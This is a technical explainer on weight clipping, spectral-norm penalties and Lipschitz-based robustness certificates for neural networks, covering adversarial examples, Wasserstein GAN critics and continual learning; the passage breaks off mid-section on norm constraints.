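# Weight clipping and Lipschitz regularisation: early limits on neural network sensitivity and why they gave no robustness guarantee

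## What must be known before a network can be called robust?

Lipschitz regularisation is a family of training methods that limit how much a neural network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Weight clipping, the crudest of them, forces every weight into a fixed interval [−c, c] after each training update. Other methods penalise the size of the weight matrices, or the gradient of the output or the loss with respect to the input. Some were first developed to stabilise the training of image generators, others to protect classifiers against small, deliberate changes to an image. On their own, these methods did not establish whether a small change that would fool the classifier existed for a given image.

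### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked how small a change to an image could be and still switch the prediction to a chosen wrong class. For an image x, they sought the shortest change r such that the network assigns the wrong class to x + r and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimiser to find approximate solutions. For every network they studied and every sample, they found a changed image that the network misclassified and that a person could hardly tell from the original. They named these inputs adversarial examples.

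Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Robustness is a claim about the worst case, so maintaining accuracy under random noise is weak evidence for it.

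A claim of that kind needs a measure of size. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, …, δ_d, two measures dominate the literature:

- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), which is ordinary Euclidean length;
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, which is the biggest change to any single pixel value.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change under consideration, measured in a stated norm. A network is robust at an input x for that budget if every input within distance ε of x gets the same predicted class as x. With an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can spread a smaller change across all the pixels or concentrate most of it in a few.

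### Attacks and certificates

One way to test a claim of robustness is to attack the network. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the prediction. If the attack fails, it gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded. Accuracy against the attacks that someone happened to try is called empirical robustness, and its record is poor. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, recall that Athalye and colleagues found inadequate protection in many of the defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, soon after the papers' acceptance was announced. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, has the same limitation because its search for the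 worst perturbation is approximate, so it minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

The alternative is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget ε changes the prediction on a given input. This makes ε a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that does change it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at ε. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the gap between the two can be wide.

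A network can be robust even if no one can prove it. It can also be easy to certify and still fragile. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the example of a linear classifier. A simple formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but if that distance is small, the certificate covers only small perturbations. They also stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate proves that it stays wrong throughout a neighbourhood of x.

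Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations (the function max(0, x), applied to each unit), and no known method does it efficiently at scale. The Lipschitz constant gives a sufficient condition for robustness that takes little computation to check.

### The Lipschitz constant

Write F(x) for the vector of scores. F is L-Lipschitz if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

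*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) describes L loosely as a bound on the slope, meaning that if the input changes by ε, the output changes by at most Lε. Strictly, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest number for which this inequality holds. Any larger number is also a valid bound, but a less useful one. The local Lipschitz constant is the smallest number for which the inequality holds within some region of inputs, such as a ball around one image. It never exceeds the global constant and can be much smaller.

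On a convex region, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of F equals the supremum of the spectral norm of its Jacobian. The Jacobian at a point is the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every pixel value. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector in ℓ2, and it measures how steep F is at that point in its steepest direction. A ReLU network has kinks where the derivative does not exist, so the supremum is taken over the points where it does. For a single score, the Jacobian reduces to the gradient, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state the result in that form in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

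The Lipschitz constant L applies to a network's scores rather than its predicted label, which jumps at decision boundaries. A classifier that uses more than one class therefore cannot be Lipschitz in its final answer. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite L, so having one does not set a network apart. The difficulty is finding the value of L or a usable bound on it.

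### From margin to certified radius

The margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose F is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the network classifies x correctly, and an attacker adds δ to x.

Let a be the resulting change in the correct class's score and b the change in the score of some rival class. These are two entries of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x), whose length is at most L‖δ‖₂, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂². The lead of the correct class over the rival changes by a − b. For two numbers with a fixed sum of squares, |a − b| is largest when they are equal in size and opposite in sign, which gives

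|a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

Each score difference is therefore √2·L-Lipschitz. The lead starts at m(x) or more, and the rival cannot catch up until the lead has shrunk to zero. The prediction stays the same for every δ with

‖δ‖₂ < m(x) / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the certificate in this form. With a margin of 3 and L = 10, the certified radius is 3/(10√2), or about 0.21. If the network misclassifies the unperturbed input, the margin is negative and the formula certifies nothing. If the margin is computed for the predicted class instead of the correct one, the formula certifies that the wrong prediction will not change within the radius.

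Once L is known, the check takes only one run of the network per image, which is a large part of the method's appeal. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion parameters.

A finer version bounds each score difference separately. Huster and colleagues compute a constant k_ij for the difference between classes i and j, and certify an image of class i if F_i(x) − F_j(x) − k_ij·ε > 0 for every other class j. This can help a good deal, for example when the last layer uses almost the same weights for "cat" and "dog". Both scores may then vary widely as the image changes, but they rise and fall together, so the gap between them hardly changes. The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which one score falls while the other rises.

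### Four requirements on L

The derivation is short, and almost all the difficulty is in finding a suitable L. It must be an upper bound on the network's sensitivity that holds throughout the ball around the input, is small relative to the margin, and uses the attacker's norm.

**L must be an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant.** Overestimating L only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but underestimating it makes the radius too large, and the certificate may be false. If the true constant in the example above is 10 and someone estimates it at 8, the formula returns a radius of 0.27 where the proof covers only 0.21. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, observes that power iteration, the usual quick method for computing the spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, whereas Gram iteration approaches it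 from above, so only Gram iteration is safe to stop early. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant is a lower bound on the smallest harmful change. But its score, CLEVER, uses an estimate of that constant, obtained by sampling gradients near the image and extrapolating their maximum with extreme value theory. Luo and colleagues therefore count CLEVER as an estimate and not a certificate.

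A correct bound applies to the network in exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a certificate can fail on the running network. Murray tested three ordinarily trained image models and found no test image whose certificate failed at the standard budgets. The false certificates he did find on these models were at radii of about two millionths or less. He then altered the MNIST model by adding a bias of one million to every unit of the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so an existing certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. For 24 of those, a search found an image within the budget that the running network classified differently. Rounding matters little for ordinary models, but it matters more if an attacker supplies the weights.

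A bound on steepness must hold everywhere in the ball around an image x, because the attacker can choose any path from x to x + δ within it. For example, the lead of the correct class might stay at 1 as the image moves in some direction, until the distance reaches 0.1, and then drop with a slope of 100. The gradient at the image is zero in that direction, but the prediction flips at a distance of 0.11.

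Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem uses a local Lipschitz constant. They fix a ball of radius R around the input, find the largest gradient of each score difference within it, and divide the predicted class's lead by that gradient. The resulting guarantee extends only to R, because the gradient outside the ball is unknown. A larger R raises this limit but may bring in larger gradients, so they choose the R that gives the strongest guarantee. They argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, so a global constant would reflect only the transitions. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

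Tsuzuku and colleagues ordered the resulting radii from smallest to largest: the radius from a computed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the radius from the true global constant, the radius from the local constant, and the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Each is no larger than the next. The most accurate are also the hardest to compute.

The Lipschitz constant L must be small relative to the margin. Dividing all of a trained network's scores by 1,000, by shrinking the last layer's weights and biases, also divides L by 1,000. The highest score is still the highest, so no decision changes on any input, and every adversarial example still works. In the running example, L drops from 10 to 0.01 and the margin drops from 3 to 0.003, so the certified radius stays at 0.21.

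A reduced Lipschitz constant L is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the margins m(x) are also known. Large margins are not evidence either unless L is known, since multiplying the scores by 1,000 also produces large margins. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) gives a general version of this point, that for any network there is a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decisions. Requiring L ≤ 1 therefore does not restrict which decisions a network can make, and does not by itself make the network robust. The useful quantity is the ratio m(x)/L. Ordinary training tends to increase m(x), because the cross-entropy loss rewards a larger lead for the correct class, but it does not penalise a large L.

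**Stated in the attacker's norm.** For any perturbation of d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞,

and for images √d is large. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows each of them to move by eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and if all of them do, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 certificate covers that attacker only if its radius is larger than 1.74. Read in the other direction, an ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. The CIFAR-10 model in Murray's study, which takes images of this size, has a standard ℓ2 budget of 0.141. That converts to an ℓ∞ guarantee of about 0.0025, less than a single step on the 0–255 scale.

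The choice of norm can reverse a comparison. On images of 28 × 28 pixels, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median ℓ2 radius of 1.02, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036. Kolter and Wong, with the same network, had certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples, which guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1. Kolter and Wong's result is therefore stronger in ℓ∞, but its ℓ2 radius is about a tenth of the one Tsuzuku and colleagues certified.

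One can also bound the network's Lipschitz constant directly in ℓ∞. The certificate has the same form, with 2 in place of √2 and the Lipschitz constant measured in ℓ∞ for both inputs and outputs. The relevant norm of a weight matrix is then the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The same function can have a small Lipschitz constant in one norm and a large one in the other. For example, an output that adds up 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, has a Lipschitz constant of 0.55 in ℓ2 and 30.7 in ℓ∞.

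### Constraints, penalties and the two early routes

Training can control sensitivity through a hard constraint or a soft penalty. The training procedure enforces a hard constraint after every update, as when clipping resets a weight that has left its interval. A soft penalty adds a term to the loss, which the optimiser balances against accuracy. The balance it reaches depends on the data, the penalty's weight and the length of training. A network trained with a penalty can still be certified if someone can compute a valid upper bound on L from the finished weights. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) counts both hard constraints and regularisation among the effective ways to control L, in methods that also include the certification check in the training loss.

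Early methods either limited the weights or penalised input gradients. Limiting the weights, by clipping them or by keeping the norm of each layer small as Szegedy and colleagues had already proposed, gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L that holds for every input, because the network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Penalising input gradients reduces the function's sensitivity directly, but only at the points where training evaluates the gradient.

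## What does weight clipping do, and what does it bound?

Weight clipping became widely known as a way to train image generators, not as a defence against attacks. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) clipped the weights of a network that scores images, because its training method fails if the score can change arbitrarily fast as the image changes. The method works with any fixed limit on that rate of change, so the paper did not need to calculate the limit's value. A robustness certificate requires a limit that is both known and small.

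### Why the critic must be Lipschitz

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. The generator follows the discriminator's gradient to make its images more convincing. Training often fails once the discriminator separates real from generated images almost perfectly. Small changes to a generated image then hardly affect the discriminator's output, so the generator has almost no gradient to follow.

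Arjovsky and colleagues traced the problem to the way the original GAN compares two distributions. With an optimal discriminator, the generator in effect minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In their example, the real data lie evenly along a vertical line segment, and the generated data lie along a parallel segment θ away horizontally. The divergence is 0 when θ is 0 and log 2 otherwise. Moving the generated segment from a distance of 10 to 1 therefore doesn't reduce the quantity that training minimises.

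They replaced the divergence with the earth-mover distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. This is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work means the mass moved times the distance it travels. For the two segments it equals |θ|, so it shrinks steadily as they approach each other. Computing it from this definition is intractable for images, but a theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality expresses it as a maximum:

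W = max over all 1-Lipschitz f of (mean of f on real data − mean of f on generated data).

A neural network called the critic serves as f. It replaces the discriminator and returns an unrestricted score instead of a probability. The Lipschitz condition keeps the maximum finite. Without it, a critic that scored real images even slightly higher on average than generated ones could increase the difference without limit by scaling up its scores.

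The theorem uses 1-Lipschitz functions, but any other constant K works. Every K-Lipschitz function is K times a 1-Lipschitz function, so the maximum becomes K times the Wasserstein distance W. The generator's gradient becomes K times as long but keeps its direction, and the same generator minimises both K·W and W. The Wasserstein distance depends only on the two distributions, so changing K does not change it. Luo and colleagues write in their survey that reducing K can reduce the distance, but their own formula divides the maximum by K, which cancels the effect.

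This argument assumes the critic can represent the best f. Arjovsky and colleagues call that a pretty strong assumption. Clipping makes it stronger, since clipped networks are only a small part of all K-Lipschitz functions.

### The algorithm

The training loop uses a clipping limit of c = 0.01, batches of 64 examples and a learning rate of 0.00005. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw 64 real images and generate 64 others.
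2. Compute the critic's mean score on each batch and update its weights so that the difference between the two means grows.
3. Clip the critic's weights to [−0.01, 0.01].
4. After five such critic updates, update the generator once so that its images score higher.

Clipping takes one comparison per weight. It keeps every weight within a fixed range, which guarantees that the network is K-Lipschitz for some K that depends only on that range and the architecture.

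Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". If the limit c is large, the weights can take a long time to reach it, which makes it harder to train the critic to its optimum. If c is small, gradients easily vanish in a network with many layers. They tried simple variants, such as projecting the weights onto a sphere, and found little difference. They kept clipping because it was simple and already performed well, and they invited others to improve on it.

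### The bound that clipping implies

Suppose a weight matrix W has m rows and n columns, and every entry lies in [−c, c]. For a vector v of length 1, each entry of Wv is the product of one row of W with v, so its size is at most the length of that row. Squaring and adding over the rows gives

‖Wv‖₂² ≤ the sum of all squared entries of W ≤ mn·c².

The spectral norm of W is therefore at most c√(mn). ReLU activations do not increase distances, so the product of the layers' limits bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

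A critic for 64 × 64 colour images, the size Arjovsky and colleagues generated, takes 12,288 input values. In this example, the critic is fully connected, with three hidden layers of 512 units and one output, and c = 0.01. The last column shows the approximate spectral norm of a matrix whose entries are each +0.01 or −0.01 at random. For a large m × n matrix of this kind, the norm is close to c(√m + √n), and for the single row of the last layer it is exactly c√n.

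| Layer | Guaranteed limit, c√(mn) | Spectral norm with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 12,288 → 512 | 25.1 | 1.33 |
| 512 → 512 | 5.12 | 0.45 |
| 512 → 512 | 5.12 | 0.45 |
| 512 → 1 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Product | 149 | 0.06 |

The bound of 149 cannot be lower, because one clipped network reaches it. If all the weights equal 0.01 and the biases are zero, every unit is active on an image with positive pixel values. Each pixel then reaches the output along 512³ paths, each contributing 0.01⁴, so the score rises by 1.34 per unit of brightness in any pixel. The gradient over all 12,288 pixels therefore has length 1.34 × √12,288, or 149.

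In the network with random signs, all the weights are just as large, but the product of its spectral norms is about 2,400 times smaller. The difference comes entirely from how the signs are arranged. A 512 × 512 matrix with entries of ±0.01 can have a spectral norm from 0.226, when its rows are orthogonal, to 5.12, when its rows are all multiples of one another. Across the four layers, the product can range from 0.013 to 149. Knowing that every weight in the critic has hit the clipping limit therefore doesn't determine its sensitivity to within a factor of 10,000.

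The bound also grows rapidly with c, because each layer contributes one factor of c. Raising c from 0.01 to 0.1 in this four-layer critic multiplies the bound by 10,000, to about 1.5 million. In a twelve-layer network, the same change multiplies the bound by a trillion.

Suppose someone uses the critic as a detector that classifies an image as real if its score is positive. Because there is only one score, the certified ℓ2 radius is the score divided by L. The bound guaranteed by clipping alone is valid but so loose that it certifies a radius of only 0.0007 for an image with a score of 0.1. For the same score, the product of the actual spectral norms in the random-sign network certifies a radius of 1.6. Computing that product requires measuring the finished weights, which anyone can also do for a network that was never clipped.

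Gouk, Pfahringer and colleagues (2018) write in *MaxGain* that clipping maintains Lipschitz continuity but that the Lipschitz constant "will not be known". This is true of the smallest constant. An upper bound is easy to write down, as above, but it reflects the worst case the clipping range allows, not the trained network.

Even this upper bound fails if the network uses batch normalisation. Gouk and colleagues explain that batch normalisation multiplies each activation by a learned scale divided by the activation's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is small, the multiplier can be large even when the weights are limited. Shrinking the weights of the preceding layer also shrinks the standard deviation, so the normalisation undoes the reduction. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues used batch normalisation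 in the critic in all their experiments. The c√(mn) calculation therefore does not apply to the critics that made clipping popular.

### What went wrong in training

Gulrajani and colleagues, including Arjovsky, studied what clipping does to a critic without training a generator. On several toy datasets, they used the real data plus Gaussian noise as fixed "generated" data and trained critics to optimality. The clipped critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the structure in the data.

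The worked example suggests why. The best 1-Lipschitz critic has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data, and the gradient can change direction from place to place. Training also pushes a clipped critic to be as steep as its limit allows, but it can approach that limit only if its weights are pushed to ±c and their signs line up. A network with such weights is close to linear, so its gradient can't change direction much to fit the data. Gulrajani and colleagues did find that the clipped weights piled up at the two ends of the interval. With the gradient penalty they proposed as a replacement, the weights did not pile up and the critics captured the structure.

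In their other experiment, they trained a 12-layer generator and a 12-layer critic, both without batch normalisation, on the Swiss Roll, a toy dataset shaped like a spiral. At each clipping threshold they tried (c = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), the gradient of the critic's loss either grew or decayed exponentially as it passed back through the layers.

The usable range of c is narrow, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each layer has 512 units, half of them are active, and the weights are ±c with random signs. The gradient then changes by a factor of about 16c at each layer. Over ten layers, it grows about 110-fold at c = 0.1 and shrinks to about a hundred-millionth at c = 0.01. It would keep its size at c = 0.0625, but only for that width and pattern of signs. If all the signs agree and all the units are active, the factor at c = 0.01 is 5.12, and the gradient explodes instead. The right c thus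 depends on the width of the network and on the trained weights, which aren't known before training.

Gulrajani and colleagues do not claim that these problems always occur in practice. Batch normalisation partly reduces them, although very deep critics often failed to converge even with it. The team also tried limiting the weights by clipping their ℓ2 norm, and with weight normalisation and two kinds of weight decay, and saw similar problems. On CIFAR-10, their replacement for clipping learned faster and reached better image quality, even with the same optimiser.

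Clipping is now mostly a point of reference in GAN research. In *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) list it as one of three practical ways to approximate a 1-Lipschitz critic, but use the gradient-penalty version as the baseline for their own method.

### Do smaller weights make attacks harder?

None of these experiments involved an attacker. No prominent study seems to have tested entry-wise clipping as a defence against adversarial inputs, so the closest evidence comes from penalties on the weights.

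Szegedy and colleagues had already varied one such penalty in 2013: weight decay, which adds to the loss a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, with a coefficient λ. They trained three linear classifiers on MNIST that differed only in λ, then searched for the smallest changes to the training images that would make each classifier misclassify all of them. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

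| Weight decay λ | Average distortion for 0% accuracy | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 7.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 20% |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so these distortions correspond to ℓ2 lengths of about 1.7, 2.8 and 3.9. Stronger weight decay made the classifier harder to fool, but the attack still succeeded on every image. The distortion needed to fool it only slightly more than doubled, while the test error nearly tripled.

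The penalty must have produced the improvement by changing the weights relative to one another, for example so that the classifier relied on more pixels. Smaller weights alone cannot explain it, because shrinking all of a classifier's scores by the same factor does not change its decisions.

These distortions are more trustworthy for linear classifiers than attack results usually are, because the loss is convex in the input, and Szegedy and colleagues note that their search method would find the exact minimum in that case. The figures are still averages, so they don't show how far any single image is from the boundary. The experiment also covers only classifiers without hidden layers. Szegedy and colleagues used very little weight decay in their deeper networks and did not vary it, so the results don't show whether the trade-off also holds for those networks.

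Szegedy and colleagues also tested each classifier on the images they had made to fool the others. The classifier with heavy weight decay (λ = 1) had an error of 22.7% on images made to fool the one with λ = 0.0001, barely above its 21.2% on unchanged training images. Its error rose to 100% on images made to fool it specifically, so testing it only on the other classifier's images would have wrongly suggested that heavy weight decay was an almost complete defence.

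*Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* (2020) penalises only the last layer, pushing the weight vectors of different classes to point in more different directions. The paper reports good accuracy under several typical attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with little loss on clean images. This robustness is empirical, and the penalty does not limit the earlier layers, which can amplify a small change to the image before it reaches the last layer.

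### Other limits on weights

Weight clipping is older than the Wasserstein GAN. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Courbariaux and colleagues used it in 2015 to train networks whose weights take only two values, where keeping the weights in a fixed interval makes them easier to binarise. Another early limit came from work on dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. In an extension called max-norm, Srivastava and colleagues limited the length of the weight vector that feeds each unit.

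Max-norm also bounds the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix. If each of the m rows has length at most r, the squared entries add up to at most m·r², so the spectral norm is at most r√m. This bound no longer depends on the number of inputs, but it grows with the number of units. With r = 1, a layer of 512 units could have a spectral norm of 22.6 if all the units had the same weight vector of length 1. Max-norm was meant to improve accuracy on new data, which doesn't require such a bound.

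Clipping can also protect networks against hardware faults. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) and its successor, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), study chips on which some of the bits that store the weights flip. Their vocabulary can mislead, because "robustness" here means that the network keeps working when its weights change, and the "adversarial" errors in the second title are also errors in the stored bits, not changes to the input image.

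Clipping helps considerably against such faults. A narrower interval makes each error smaller in absolute terms, but it also makes the weights smaller, so the error relative to the weights may not shrink. The 2020 paper instead attributes the benefit to the network relying on more of its weights. Cross-entropy loss pushes the network towards large scores, and with small weights it can produce these only by using many weights at once. Damage to a few of them then matters less. In support of this, the benefit shrank when the researchers added label smoothing, which weakens the push towards very confident predictions. At a bit error rate of 1%, a clipped network's error rose from 13.08% without label smoothing to 29.4% with it.

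The clipped networks in this work had more weights at large values, as did the critic networks of Gulrajani and colleagues, whose weights gathered at the ends of the interval. In both cases the loss favours large outputs or steep slopes, and clipping leads training to use more weights to produce them. This helps fault tolerance but gives no reason to expect a less sensitive function, because the spectral norm comes close to c√(mn) when many weights act together.

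### Clipping in continual and reinforcement learning

Elsayed and colleagues revived clipping in 2024 to address loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains on a changing stream of tasks often becomes worse at learning new ones. Growing weights are one suspected cause, since a typical update changes a large weight by only a small fraction. Weight decay counters the growth by pulling every weight towards zero, and a related method pulls every weight towards its initial value. Both also pull on weights that are still useful, whereas clipping leaves a weight alone until it reaches the limit.

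Weight clipping can also use a separate limit for each layer instead of a single limit c. If the initial weights of layer l come from the interval [−s_l, s_l], training clips that layer's weights and biases to [−κs_l, κs_l], where κ is usually between 1 and 5. One suggested choice is s_l = 1/√n_l, where n_l is the number of inputs to each unit. Layers with more inputs then get tighter limits, which avoids some of the difficulty of choosing one c for all layers.

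The experiments tested learning under several kinds of change:

- **New data.** A network trained on half of CIFAR-10 and then on the other half ended with lower test accuracy than one trained on everything at once. Clipping the weights once, between the two halves, removed this gap. Clipping at every step improved accuracy in both stages.
- **New tasks.** In three streams of images, either the pixels or the labels changed places every few thousand examples. When the pixels moved, almost all the methods designed to preserve plasticity held their performance. When the labels moved, only clipping kept improving, probably because the network could build on features it had already learned.
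- **Reinforcement learning.** On simulated robots, long training with PPO, a standard algorithm, can make performance collapse. Clipping prevented this in the environments shown, which were the ones where collapse occurs. On Atari games, clipping greatly improved two other algorithms when they made ten times the default number of updates per step of play.

Elsayed and colleagues cite protection against adversarial attacks as a known benefit of smaller Lipschitz constants, but they did not attack any of their networks.

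Their theorem is that a clipped, fully connected network with activations such as ReLU is k-Lipschitz in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute changes) for some number k. Unclipped networks of this kind also have a finite constant, but clipping ensures that a single k holds throughout training, whatever the data. The proof gives k as κ^L times the product of s_l·m_l over the L layers, where m_l is the number of units in layer l.

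For the network in the MNIST experiments, with hidden layers of 300 and 150 units and s_l = 1/√n_l, the bound is about 76 at κ = 1 and 606 at κ = 2. An attacker who can change each of the 784 pixels by 0.1 can make an ℓ1 change of 78.4. Even at κ = 1, the bound therefore limits the total shift in the scores only to about 5,900, which is too large to certify a classifier with ordinary margins.

According to a corollary, clipping also limits how much an update to the weights can change the network's output. The proof applies the constant k, which limits the effect of changes to the input, to changes in the weights. But the effect of a weight also depends on the size of the input it multiplies, so the conclusion holds only if inputs are bounded. Pixel values meet this condition, but the corollary omits it.

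Two later methods limit whole layers instead of single weights. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2025) shrink each layer slightly after every update, so that its size drifts back towards its initial value. They also rescale the biases so that, in an ordinary ReLU network, all the outputs are multiplied by the same constant. Each rescaling therefore leaves every decision and every adversarial example unchanged. Any effect on robustness would have to come from the training that follows. Oh and colleagues compared the method with weight decay and resetting methods on accuracy and plasticity.

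*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) limits the singular values of each weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. At regular intervals, it clips them to the range [1/c, c], with c = 2 in continual learning and c = 4 in reinforcement learning. Kastner et al. argue that limiting only the largest singular value does not preserve plasticity, because the small ones can keep shrinking until gradients along those directions are too weak for the network to learn a new task.

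Immediately after such a step with c = 2, a fully connected layer of any width can stretch a vector by at most a factor of 2. Clipping the entries of a 512 × 512 layer guarantees the same bound only if the limit is 0.0039 or lower. A matrix whose entries all have magnitude 0.0039 and random signs would have a spectral norm of about 0.18.

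## Does penalising the norm of each layer control the network?

In the paper that introduced adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues also suggested limiting them by penalising the Lipschitz bound of each layer during training. For a ReLU layer, this bound is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. They computed the bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier, but did not try the penalty. They hoped the penalty might improve accuracy on new images.

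"Intriguing properties of neural networks" notes that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, whereas "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear". The guarantee holds only if the bounds are small relative to the margin. If a network has a product bound of 1 and a margin of 0.01 on an image, its certified ℓ2 radius around that image is only 0.007.

Four methods from 2017 and 2018 applied this idea. Only one, Parseval networks, was designed to defend against attacks. The others were meant to improve generalisation (accuracy on new data) or image generators.

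### A penalty on the spectral norm

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added this term to the training loss:

(λ/2) · (σ(W₁)² + … + σ(W_L)²),

where σ(W_l) is the spectral norm of layer l and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay penalises the squares of all the singular values, so it shrinks a layer in every direction. The new penalty acts only on the largest singular value, which leaves the layer freer to fit the data.

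Computing the largest singular value of a weight matrix W, its spectral norm, exactly after every update would be slow, so spectral norm regularisation approximates it with power iteration. This starts from a random vector, which is a mixture of the matrix's singular directions. Multiplying by W and then by its transpose scales each part of the mixture by the square of its singular value. After enough rounds, the part with the largest singular value dominates, and the vector points almost entirely in that direction. The factor by which W stretches the vector is then close to the spectral norm.

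Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient of the loss on a batch of images.
2. For each layer, run one round of power iteration, starting from the vector left over from the previous step. This gives estimates of σ and of the two singular vectors u and v that go with it.
3. Add λσuvᵀ to the gradient for that layer's weights.
4. Update the weights.

One round is enough in practice because the weights change little between steps, so the old vector is already close to the right direction.

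The penalty helped most with large batches, which tend to hurt generalisation. With batches of 4,096 images, a VGG network on CIFAR-10 reached 88.5% test accuracy with the penalty, 86.3% with weight decay and 85.8% with no regularisation. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better than the penalty in two of the four settings. Yoshida and Miyato found that the generalisation gap grew with the gradient of the loss at the test images, which fits their view that sensitivity harms accuracy. They did not attack the trained networks or compute a robustness certificate.

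Penalising the norm of each layer cannot ensure low sensitivity on test data, although the paper proposing the method says it does. The norms settle where the penalty and the classification loss balance, which no one knows before training. The penalty also adds the squared norms, while the bound on the network's sensitivity is the product of the norms. Three layers with norms of 2, 2 and 2 have a sum of squares of 12 and a product of 8. With norms of 1, 1 and 4, the sum of squares is 18 and the product is 4, so the penalty favours the first network even though its bound is twice as high.

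### Setting the norm to a chosen value

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) divides each weight matrix in a GAN's discriminator by its spectral norm instead of penalising the norm. Training stores an unrestricted matrix W for each layer, but the network computes its output with W/σ(W), where σ(W) is the spectral norm, again estimated by power iteration. The gradient passes through the division, so updates to W account for the normalisation. Each layer then nominally has a spectral norm of 1, and the product of these norms is nominally 1 too.

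Spectral normalisation constrains the norm of each layer and was intended to stabilise training. On CIFAR-10, a GAN trained with it reached an Inception score (an automatic measure of image quality, where higher is better) of 7.42, compared with 6.41 for weight clipping and 6.68 for the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues. Miyato and colleagues also examined the singular values of the trained discriminators. With clipping, a few large values dominated in most layers, so those layers effectively used only a few features of the image. With spectral normalisation, the values were more evenly spread. Miyato and colleagues did not report a robustness certificate, which a discriminator does not need.

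Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, used a constraint with an adjustable limit λ. After every update they replace each weight matrix W by

W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ).

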